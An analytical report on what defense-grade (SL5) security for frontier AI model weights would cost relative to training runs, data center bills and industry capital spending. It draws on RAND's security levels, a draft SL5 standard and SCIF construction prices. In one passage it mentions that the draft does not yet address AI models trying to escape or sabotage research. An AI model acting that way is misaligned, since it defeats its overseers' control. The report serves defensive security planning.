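# The cost of defense-grade security as a share of frontier AI compute spending

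## What is being estimated, and as a share of what?

Defense-grade security for frontier AI is protection strong enough to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. Proposals for it borrow heavily from classified government work: hardened buildings, networks with no outside connection, encrypted hardware, constant monitoring, and staff who have passed background checks. These measures all cost money, and several also slow the computers or leave them idle. The cost can be expressed as a share of spending on a single training run, a data center, a developer's total yearly computing, or the cloud industry's capital investment. The largest of these is thousands of times the smallest, so the share depends heavily on which one is used.

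### Model weights and who wants them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The American research organization RAND singled them out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they combine a developer's whole investment in chips, training data and better methods. Reproducing the weights requires all of that, but someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture, which RAND thought the thief might be able to infer from the stolen file, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

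States have reasons to steal a model beyond saving the cost of training. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build a better model, so a rival government has reason to steal or sabotage it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, makes the economic case with a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 7 percent, or about $7 trillion a year, to world output over a decade. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the commercial value of a set of weights at potentially billions of dollars. Governments already treat the models as strategic goods. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign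 by necessity*).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, but the developers had already shared those models with outsiders. The lack of documented thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

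### The five security levels and the SL5 attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. They sorted the defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is designed to defend against a class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some measures that enter at this level |
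|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guarded data centers, encryption of weights in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to weights, insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
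| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading cyber powers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the host machine while the chip processes it.

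SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation, and the same governments can be attackers at both levels. SL4 covers the operations that such states can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the handful they care about most. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, lists the resources that RAND attaches to each class. An SL4 attacker has up to $10 million, about 100 people and a year. An SL5 attacker has up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, and infrastructure that its government built over decades.

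That $1 billion is the limit on the attacker's budget for one operation, and it has no fixed relation to what the defender spends. RAND also warns against using the cost of an attack as a measure of security, since a state that already owns the tools, implants and undisclosed software flaws pays far less for its next operation than an outsider starting from nothing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. No government would spend $1 billion to avoid a $200 million training run that it could carry out itself. SL5 is therefore meant for cases where the model is worth many times what it cost to train, or where the attacker cannot get the chips.

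Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, government and data center operators. Their draft standard of March 2026 comes closest to an itemized list of what would have to be bought. It requires an air gap, meaning no network connection between the protected system and the outside. The protected system contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where machines may access the weights of the protected models. The buildings must follow some of the US rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities, the rooms and buildings accredited for classified intelligence work) and have shielding against spying through stray electromagnetic signals. The AI chips must decrypt data only on the chip and encrypt traffic between chips. Staff are vetted at five levels, and some operations need approval from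 two people.

Nobody has built SL5 security. RAND judged in 2024 that it was not then possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to have prepared enough to activate it within six months of deciding to. Commercial AI chips still lack some of the features the Task Force asks for. Experts also disagree about what would be enough. RAND's interviewees ranged from those who thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone to those who thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A cost estimate for SL5 is therefore an estimate for a list of measures, and whether those measures would provide the intended security is an open question.

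### What counts as overhead

Security overhead is the extra cost of obtaining the same useful computation under defense-grade security, as a percentage of the cost without it. This includes the cost of making up for any computation lost to security measures. Suppose a developer adds security to a data center and spends 5 percent more, but the chips get through 10 percent less work. To finish the same work, the developer would need about 11 percent more capacity (1 ÷ 0.9) at the higher price, so the overhead is nearly 17 percent, although the accounts show only a 5 percent increase.

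A developer can also accept the slowdown and finish the model later. Its spending then stays the same, but in a race between developers the delay may hurt it more than paying for extra capacity would. Pricing the slowdown as the cost of replacement capacity puts it in the same unit as the other costs, but assumes that the extra chips and power are available.

Incremental cost is what security adds to a project, while total cost is the price of the whole secure project, including chips. The two are easy to confuse because proposals for secure facilities tend to come with one large number. If a hypothetical secure site costs $50 billion and an ordinary site with the same chips costs $44 billion, security adds $6 billion, or 14 percent of the ordinary cost. Quoting the full $50 billion as "the cost of SL5" would overstate the cost of security about eightfold.

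One-off and recurring costs need a common footing too. The usual method is to annualize: spread the cost of buildings and equipment over their years of use, with an allowance for the cost of capital, and add the yearly running costs. The multiplier for this is the capital recovery factor,

CRF = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the discount rate and n the useful life in years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings in its model of a large data center. Those values fit a discount rate of about 6.5 percent with lives of about five years for the equipment and eleven for the building.

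Because the two factors differ, the annual cost of extra security depends on what the money buys. A billion dollars of extra concrete and shielding costs $130 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the $8.5 billion annual cost of Epoch AI's model data center. A billion dollars of extra security hardware, which is retired along with the servers it protects, costs $240 million a year, or about 3 percent. A billion dollars a year spent on guards, investigators and monitoring staff counts in full, at about 12 percent.

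### The yearly bill of a large data center

Epoch AI modeled a typical American data center owned by one of the large cloud companies, with 1 gigawatt of capacity for computing equipment. The site is filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, racks that each hold 72 AI chips. In the base case, it costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt. An earlier version of the model, with older chips in a 100-megawatt site, gave $10.8 million per megawatt.

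The yearly cost of computing depends by far the most on how long the equipment is assumed to last. It rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Nobody knows which is right when a new generation of chips comes out every year or two. An owner who scraps equipment early pays far more per year of computing, so a fixed security cost is a smaller share of the total. Security costing $1 billion a year would equal 8 percent of the yearly computing cost with a three-year life and 14 percent with a seven-year life.

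The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's yearly model counts only power for the computing equipment, while announcements often give the power of the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts typical construction and equipment costs at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Scaling the yearly model by that ratio, a site with 1 gigawatt of total power would cost roughly $5.8 billion a year. The lower capital figure is consistent with Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which puts construction and computing equipment at $32 billion for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has a capacity of about 1 gigawatt.

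Security premiums apply to particular parts of compute spending, so the total has to be broken down by component. Electricity is the easiest component to calculate because Epoch AI gives every input. A gigawatt of equipment runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to its power use. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year.

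The $44 billion capital cost consists of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Multiplying these by their capital recovery factors gives $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year. Adding power brings the total to $9.6 billion, more than the base case of $8.5 billion, so the yearly model must use somewhat cheaper inputs. The four-to-one ratio between the two yearly costs is probably more reliable than their dollar amounts. Applying it to what remains of the $8.5 billion after power gives $6.3 billion for hardware and $1.6 billion for the building and other items.

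| Part of the bill | $ billion a year | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5.2 | 61% | Hardware total less networking |
| Networking | 1.1 | 13% | Assumption: 15 to 20% of hardware |
| Building, substations, land, maintenance, taxes | 1.5 | 18% | Remainder |
| Power | 0.6 | 7% | Calculated from the inputs of Epoch AI |
| Site staff | 0.1 | 1% | Assumption: 500 people at $200,000 each |
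| Total | 8.5 | 100% | Epoch AI, base case |

The networking figure is the weakest because it relies on an assumed share. The split between hardware and building is better supported. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), estimates that a gigawatt costs $9 billion to $11 billion a year, including $6 billion to $7 billion for computing hardware and $1 billion to $2 billion for infrastructure. The hardware and building figures above fall within these ranges. The post differs on running costs, such as electricity and maintenance, which it puts at $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion.

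Part of that gap may come from the price of electricity. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a news article about an analyst's estimate, puts power at about $1.3 billion a year, assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that draws its full gigawatt around the clock. At Epoch AI's price, the same consumption would cost $0.7 billion. The analyst also regards staff costs as negligible, though the article's figure of eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex is too low to take literally. Even if staff costs were ten times the figure above, they would only be about as large as networking costs. Staff costs here cover people who work at the site, and the salaries of a developer's researchers are not part of the data center's costs.

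Computing hardware accounts for nearly three quarters of the spending, so a security measure that affects the chips can raise the total cost much more than one that affects the building. Increasing the cost of the building by 50 percent would add at most 9 percent to the yearly bill, while slowing the chips by 10 percent would add 11 percent. Idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones because stopping them saves only electricity. Each hour of complete standstill at this site wastes about $900,000.

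### One security bill, several denominators

Training runs are the smallest denominator, and their cost figures go out of date fastest. The costs that RAND cites for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are already outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in leading-edge costs at a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, Gemini Ultra's $200 million would become $1.6 billion to $8.6 billion after three years. This is an extrapolation across a wide range, and no developer has confirmed a cost within it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious figure of hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a closed model.

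A final training run is also the wrong unit for most security costs. It lasts only part of a year, while the building, guards and vetting program are needed year-round. It also excludes earlier experiments and the computing used to serve the finished model. Thiergart and colleagues expect that more and more of the value of the models SL5 is meant to protect will come from research inside the company, which would make the final run an even worse measure of what the developer is protecting.

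A developer's yearly bill covers both training and inference, the running of finished models. Because the same sites can do both, capacity offers one way to approximate the bill. At the two prices per gigawatt above, a developer that fully uses 2 gigawatts all year pays roughly $17 billion to $22 billion. The split between training and inference does not change this total, but it matters a good deal for security.

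The largest denominator is the cloud industry's capital spending. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, by Tom's Hardware (2026), adds up the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results. The total is 77 percent higher than the year before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

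The table compares a fixed security bill of $1 billion a year with each. The $1 billion is a round number for comparison, not an estimate of what SL5 costs.

| Denominator | Date | Amount | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 (RAND) | 2023 model | $78 million | about 1,300% |
| Training Gemini Ultra (RAND) | 2023 model | nearly $200 million | about 500% |
| A leading training run, extrapolated from Gemini Ultra | 2026 | $1.6–8.6 billion | 12–63% |
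| 1 GW data center, yearly, base case (Epoch AI) | Undated; 2024 power prices | $8.5 billion | 12% |
| The same with 3-year and 7-year equipment life (Epoch AI) | As above | $13 billion and $7 billion | 8% and 14% |
| 1 GW data center, yearly (*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)*) | October 2025 | $9–11 billion | 9–11% |
| Training and inference for a developer using 2 GW, calculated | 2025–26 prices | $17–22 billion | 5–6% |
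| Capital spending of four cloud companies (Tom's Hardware) | Plans for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.14% |

The same sum is 10 percent of a round $10 billion facility bill. Correct arithmetic can also give 0.14 percent, which makes defense-grade security sound trivial, or 1,300 percent, which makes it sound ruinous.

The industry figure is the more misleading of the two. It compares a yearly running cost with a year's capital spending, which buys equipment that lasts several years, and most of that capacity will never hold a model that needs SL5. The facility's annualized bill avoids both problems. It also fits the security measures better, since walls, guards, air gaps and encrypted chips all belong to a particular site.

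Only some security costs shrink as a share of compute spending when that spending grows. A vetting program or a security operations center costs much the same for one building or for three, so its share falls as developers expand. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But if encryption reduces chip throughput by 10 percent, it does so at every site that uses it. An estimate that consists mainly of fixed costs will therefore fall each year as a share of compute spending, while one that consists mainly of lost computing speed will stay the same.

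Scaling an estimate from one site to a whole developer also requires knowing how much of the developer's computing sits behind the air gap. The draft SL5 standard covers development, training and internal use of the protected models. Serving the public is harder to do under the standard, because customers reach models over the internet, and RAND thought that running production models at SL5 would need further research and new hardware. Suppose half of a developer's computing serves customers with less sensitive models from ordinary data centers. A 20 percent overhead on the other, protected half then adds 10 percent to the developer's total computing bill. That figure no longer applies if the developer also wants to sell access to its most capable model, because the model's weights must then either leave the protected network or stay there behind an interface that does not yet exist.

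## What total costs have researchers and national-project proposals published?

Two proposals for securing frontier AI at national scale give a total cost, and both totals cover far more than security. In a plan for a government-led sprint to SL5, published by the think tank IFP (Institute for Progress), Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) expect a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks) to cost "significantly more" than $300 billion a year.

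Researchers have also published smaller figures. Harris and Harris, who write for the firm Gladstone AI, also give a cost for repairing one physical weakness in a data center. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, mentions a 10 percent slowdown in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on the race to superintelligence.

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Is security separate? |
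|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | "Tens of billions" of dollars | Full-scale SL5 facilities of unstated size | No |
| Harris and Harris | "Significantly more" than $300 billion a year | A national project: computing, security, control of the AI, governance | No |
| Harris and Harris | A few hundred thousand dollars | One repair at one site | Yes |
| *Situational Awareness* | 10% slowdown | Friction at an AI company, as an illustration | Yes, but nobody measured it |

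### What "tens of billions" would buy

Nevo gives the figure in a single sentence about constructing "facilities", without stating the number of sites, their capacity in megawatts or the spending period. Nevo also doesn't break the figure down into chips, buildings, power and security. Under the plan, the government would own the facilities and public-private partnerships would run them, following the model of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This arrangement doesn't settle whether AI companies would bring their own chips.

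A large data center costs tens of billions of dollars even with ordinary security. At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $20 billion buys about 450 megawatts and $90 billion buys about 2 gigawatts. The added cost of security therefore depends on the data center's size, which Nevo does not state. For three sizes, the table below subtracts the price with ordinary security from the total, assuming the total covers one complete site, including chips. Each percentage is the amount left for security as a share of the price with ordinary security.

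| Total funding | 0.25 GW (ordinary price $11 billion) | 0.5 GW ($22 billion) | 1 GW ($44 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 82% | Too little for the ordinary site | Too little for the ordinary site |
| $30 billion | 173% | 36% | Too little for the ordinary site |
| $50 billion | 355% | 127% | 14% |
| $90 billion | 718% | 309% | 105% |

The results range from 14 percent to more than 700 percent, and in three cases the total would not cover the cost of an ordinary site. None of the results supports treating the whole total as the cost of security. Of the $50 billion for a one-gigawatt site, for example, $30 billion would buy computing hardware that any site of that size would need.

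The government might instead pay for the buildings, power equipment and security while the companies supply the chips. Epoch AI puts the ordinary cost of everything except computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt. A government budget of "tens of billions" could mean $20 billion for a one-gigawatt site, which would leave $6 billion for security. Annualized at Epoch AI's factor for buildings, that is $0.8 billion a year, or 9 percent of the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost. It could also mean $30 billion, which would leave $16 billion for security. That is $2.1 billion a year, or 24 percent of the yearly cost.

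The figure also predates the work that would make it more precise. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study to develop detailed construction requirements, then building small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, and then moving to full-scale construction. The pilots would probably provide the first usable cost figure, because their builders would know how many chips they had protected and how much the protection cost. Until then, "tens of billions" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a government program.

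Construction is only part of the sprint. Nevo also asks for research into chips that resist physical attack, methods for rewriting insecure software, a map of the hardware supply chain, and quarterly mock attacks led by US intelligence and military cyber agencies, but gives no cost estimate for any of these. Much of the research would serve every developer, and the government might pay for it. In that case, little of the cost would appear in any one developer's overhead, but the country would still bear it.

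### More than $300 billion a year

Harris and Harris base their estimate on spending across the whole industry. They note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it related to AI. That total is almost 20 percent of US federal discretionary spending. They conclude that a national project would cost significantly more than $300 billion per year because it would also need security, control of the AI and governance.

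The $300 billion therefore covers ordinary investment, and the part that includes security has no figure. Adding 10 percent would bring the total to $330 billion and adding 50 percent would bring it to $450 billion, either of which could count as "significantly more". A national project would also probably not need to match the spending of the entire cloud industry.

Four cloud companies alone planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 2.4 times the figure Harris and Harris started from. If security costs 10 percent of whatever the industry builds, the added cost has grown from $30 billion to more than $70 billion, but it has barely changed if security consists mostly of fixed programs. Their estimate does not show which is the case.

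Harris and Harris want private investors to keep funding AI capabilities in return for a share of the proceeds. The government would directly fund security, control and oversight, because investors have too little reason to. A separate price for security would be important to this project, since Congress would have to appropriate something close to the incremental cost of security as its own budget item.

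Harris and Harris provide one incremental price for security. In November 2024, they toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The group identified an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Harris and Harris estimated that fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, that is 0.015 percent of the facility's price.

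For comparison, six months of such a facility are worth about $190 million, assuming the ratio of yearly cost to construction cost in Epoch AI's figures. The repair would pay for itself if it removed a 0.2 percent chance of one such outage. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because the published report redacts the method of attack. But even if the repair cost ten times as much, it would pay for itself by removing a 2 percent chance of such an outage.

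Multiplying this price by the number of weaknesses in a data center would underestimate the total cost, because Harris and Harris chose the example for being cheap. They contrast it with "much more expensive" repairs, such as redesigning the campus to prevent spying through stray signals, monitoring the cables between buildings, and securing the supply of parts as strictly as for fighter jets. They don't give prices for these repairs. Data center operators told them that some parts have no supplier outside China, so a buyer could not get a quote for a trusted version until someone set up a factory to make it.

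There is also little precedent on which to base a cost estimate. A former cyber operative whom Harris and Harris interviewed knew of no ultra-secure project of this size that had needed so much specialized equipment at short notice. Classified buildings and secure computer rooms exist, but scaling their costs up to a gigawatt site adds uncertainty.

### Retrofits, new sites and the price of being ready

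The total cost also depends on whether developers can upgrade their existing data centers. Harris and Harris report that several teams have studied this and reached the preliminary conclusion that retrofitting to the necessary level is not feasible. A security expert who works with AI companies told them that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". He thought SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

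The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, makes a milder claim in the executive summary of *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. The summary gives no figure for the savings. Nevo leaves the question open and wants the feasibility study to look for existing sites that could be converted.

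Even if retrofits are impossible, SL5 costs a developer that is already expanding only the security premium on its next site. The developer would have spent $44 billion on the next gigawatt anyway, and its older data centers can keep running less sensitive work.

The cost is much higher for a developer that has to move quickly. If it moves its protected work to a new one-gigawatt site and has no other use for the old one for a year, the idle site still costs about $8 billion, which is its usual yearly cost minus electricity. That would add about as much as the computing itself costs, before any spending on security. Developers with growing demand would probably fill the old site sooner, but timing can affect the cost so much that an estimate for SL5 should include a schedule.

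Much of the work the proposals call for is preparation. Nevo wants the United States to have the tools for SL5 ready without necessarily deploying all of them. The SL5 Task Force has a similar aim. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page published by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives an activation time of three to six months. A data center can take well over a year to build, so a developer that wants SL5 as an option has to pay for the building and choose the chips before it knows whether it will need SL5.

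That creates two costs, one for being ready for SL5 and one for operating at it. For illustration, if security added $2 billion to a site's construction, it would add $260 million a year, or 3 percent of the yearly bill, whether or not the developer ever activated SL5. The costs of slower computing, intensive monitoring and staff restrictions would mostly begin at activation. Readers who don't know which cost a published total covers could overestimate the cost of preparing for SL5 or greatly underestimate the cost of operating at it.

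### The 10 percent slowdown

Aschenbrenner's security chapter lists many measures but does not estimate their cost. The 10 percent figure comes from an argument about competition: a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security may fall behind its rivals, so each company has a reason to delay. Aschenbrenner argues that the country would still be better off if every company accepted the slowdown, because progress at 90 percent of full speed is worth more than faster progress that a rival state steals.

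The 10 percent slowdown in Aschenbrenner's argument applies to a company's research as a whole, so the earlier conversion, which turned a 10 percent loss of chip output into an 11 percent overhead, does not apply. Waiting for approvals and working in restricted rooms would slow research even if the chips ran at full speed, and buying more chips would not necessarily make up for it. Aschenbrenner also offers no evidence for the number, and the argument would work just as well with 5 or 20 percent.

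If every developer adopts the same security measures, no company falls behind the others, so the competitive disadvantage largely disappears. Each company still bears the expense of the chips, buildings and working time. A rule that binds the whole industry could therefore make SL5 much easier for companies to accept without making it any cheaper.

Aschenbrenner thinks that data centers that run finished models need the same protection as those that train them. This affects the total cost because he thinks the fleets for running models will probably be much larger than the training clusters. He also expects companies to be under great pressure to use these fleets for automated AI research, which would expose the weights to theft there.

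Estimates that cover only training omit the cost of securing the computing that serves customers, which could double the estimate. In the earlier example, a 20 percent overhead on half of a developer's computing added 10 percent to its total bill. If the other half also has to meet SL5, the overhead adds 20 percent, and possibly more, because serving customers from an isolated network is difficult.

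### Lists without prices

The most detailed documents describe what a secure developer would have to do without giving the cost. The main chapters of RAND's report contain no price for any security level, and state only that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next. RAND offers the levels as a starting point for security teams and explicitly not as a complete standard.

RAND also recommends an order for the work, which affects when developers have to spend the money. They should first gather all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, reduce the number of people who can access them, and harden the software those people use. They should generally finish one level before starting the next. But a developer that has to move up several levels within a few years should start the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel. It would then be paying for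 parts of SL4 and SL5 while its defenses were still at SL2 or SL3.

Some of the items are not for sale, such as a device that RAND recommends developing to run production models at SL5. It would be similar to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies use to hold encryption keys, but designed for AI models. The price would include the cost of developing the device, and each buyer's share of that cost would depend on how many AI developers bought it.

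The Task Force's draft standard is more specific, but version 0.1 deliberately covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chip features and vetting programs. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so it states only what to add to or change in that catalog. It gives no prices for its rules on facilities, staff and suppliers.

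An estimate that priced every item in the SL5 draft would be too low, because Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. They plan to build the full version on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which is for classified cloud systems. A large cloud company that already does classified work will have many of these controls in place, so they would not all be an extra cost. An AI company that doesn't do such work would have to add far more of them.

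The draft also leaves the developer some decisions that affect the cost. If the developer is concerned about sabotage and theft of research methods, and not only theft of weights and encryption keys, a different amount of the building code for classified facilities applies. The developer also sets its own limit on how much data may leave the protected systems. The draft does not yet include measures against AI models that might try to escape or sabotage research, but Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address this risk.

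Thiergart and colleagues also leave three larger questions open: whether private background checks are good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in training data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. If the links cannot, developers might have to give up training one model across several sites, and would then need enough power and chips in one place. That would be expensive, and the expense would not appear in a list of equipment.

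The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) helps explain why prices are so scarce. It compares the most widely used security standards with the way AI training clusters work, and finds that none was designed for that setting. Companies must either treat their clusters like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls, so two contractors bidding on "a data center secure against foreign states" might be pricing quite different buildings.

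The foundation's executive summary also gives no total, but it mentions a cost that is not in construction budgets. Stopping a training run to investigate a suspected intrusion wastes expensive computing time, which complicates a company's decision to stop.

These documents are also not fully independent of one another. Nevo is the first author of RAND's report. Aschenbrenner calls that report the best public resource on the subject and says he cannot give a proper account of the requirements himself. Harris and Harris use it as their starting point, and the Task Force took the term SL5 from it. Their agreement on isolated networks and stronger chip security therefore mostly reflects one body of expert opinion.

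Departures from that shared list usually add to it. Harris and Harris object that RAND considered only theft of the weights, leaving out attacks meant to destroy the data center and the special problems of training across several sites. They argue that a developer that loses its secure site to sabotage would have to stop work or move to a less secure site, where the weights are easier to steal. If they are right, the cost of SL5 should include protection against physical destruction, even for a buyer who cares only about theft.

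### What the experts disagree about

Even a finished list of security measures with firm prices would leave the cost of the intended protection uncertain, because experts disagree about what the highest security levels require. RAND interviewed 32 people: 14 working at frontier AI companies, four who had previously worked at one, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but they differed over details at SL3 and over the basic question of what would be enough at SL4 and SL5.

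Some experts in RAND's report considered the SL3 measures sufficient. If they are right, defense-grade security costs no more than SL3, and any further spending is wasted. Others thought that no system could resist a top-priority state operation, in which case no budget would buy the protection SL5 is meant to provide, and the SL5 measures would at best stop lesser attackers. RAND reports this range of views without saying how many experts held each, so a cost estimate can't be based on the majority view.

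Aschenbrenner cites a security expert whose view falls between these extremes. The expert estimated that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, even an all-out private effort would probably fail to stop it, and that bringing the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project. On this view, the cost depends on who does the work as well as on which security measures are used. Government vetting and testing might also shift some costs from the developer to taxpayers, which would lower the developer's measured overhead without reducing the total cost.

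The experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that a developer cannot secure its weights unless it limits access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others considered such a limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better software could ease the conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. The cost of restricting access would then depend heavily on how good that software is.

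There was a similar dispute over limits on how fast data can leave the protected systems. One group considered the limits extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while another thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work. Both groups would count the same equipment cost, but the first would add almost nothing for lost work and the second might add more than the equipment cost.

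The experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security infrastructure is needed and that confidential computing is valuable, so an estimate can include both with some confidence. RAND described confidential computing in mid-2024 as feasible soon but not yet ready for production. The experts agreed more on which measures belong on the list than on which matter most. A developer that could afford only half of the SL5 measures would therefore have little guidance on which half to buy, and an analyst cannot safely limit the estimate to a cheaper subset.

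## What does it cost to build a data center to classified-facility standards?

The building is probably the easiest part of SL5 to price, because the US government has built secure rooms for decades and has published some of the costs. Based on those costs, classified-style construction would probably add 2 to 12 percent to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site, with a best guess of about 5 percent. Most of the published costs are for offices, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of an AI data center. The estimate also assumes that the chips go into use on schedule. If they sit installed but unused for a year while the building awaits security approval, the delay could cost twice as much as the added construction.

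### What the draft standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues divide an SL5 site into Red Zones, where machines may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. All hardware on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, as must every desk where staff use that network. The building rules therefore cover whole server halls and any remote offices, as well as the machines that hold the weights.

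Red Zones follow a subset of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for building SCIFs.

| Requirement | What it guards against | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken, soundproofed walls, floor and ceiling, with no windows | Break-ins and eavesdropping | Building |
| Radio shielding and conditioned power for the whole Red Zone | Spying through stray signals and power lines | Building and electrical system |
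| Shielded racks for machines that work with protected weights | The same, at the source | Computing hardware |
| Entrances with two interlocking doors | People slipping in behind authorized staff | Building |
| Alarms and motion sensors, with a response within 5 to 15 minutes | Undetected entry | Security equipment and guards |
| Hardened, alarmed conduit for weight-enclave cables that leave the Red Zone | Wiretaps | Networking |

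Commercial data centers already have fences, alarms and controlled doors, so only part of the cost of those items is extra. Nearly all of the cost of shielding would probably be extra, because the Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards rarely recommend adequate protection against stray signals outside classified settings. Stray signals are a realistic threat to AI hardware, which IAPS considers poorly defended against attackers who measure its emissions to work out encryption keys.

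The site's layout also affects the price. Under the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), a US facility that keeps secret material in open storage needs walls reinforced with metal mesh or plywood. A standard wall is enough if other layers of security surround the facility, so a fenced and guarded campus could spend less on walls. The document also advises designers to keep cables inside the secure perimeter where they can, rather than run them through protected conduit, which needs regular inspection. One large Red Zone should therefore cost less than several small ones with the same total floor area.

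### Prices per square foot

The most detailed public prices come from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a spreadsheet for early budget estimates. The guidance expired in 2014. To estimate the extra cost of making a space a SCIF, a planner adds up factors for the SCIF's size, threat, shielding and location, then multiplies the sum by the price per square foot of an ordinary military office building.

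The guidance gives the example of a brigade headquarters in the United States with a 7,500-square-foot SCIF that needs no shielding. With office space priced at $252 per square foot, the SCIF adds $202 per square foot for extra construction and another $227 for "security administration," which pays for security staff to plan and watch the construction so that nobody plants a device in the walls.

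An SL5 data hall would be far larger and would face a more serious threat. These are the factors for a US facility of that kind, with the values for an unshielded building in brackets:

| Attribute | Extra construction | Security administration |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 square feet or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Highest threat category | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shielding | 1.00 (0.30) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| US labor | 0.10 | 0 |
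| Total | 1.40 (0.70) | 1.30 (1.20) |

The extra cost is 2.7 times the office price with shielding and 1.9 times without it. At an office price of $252 per square foot, that is about $680 or $480 per square foot in 2012 dollars. Assuming construction prices have roughly doubled since then, the extra cost today would be about $1,360 or $960. These figures may be somewhat high because the $252 price is for a small space, and large buildings usually cost less per square foot.

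Two trade sources give figures of the same order of magnitude. In *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, puts the cost of a compliant area at several times that of traditional office space. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a complete SCIF, which would make the extra cost lower than calculated here.

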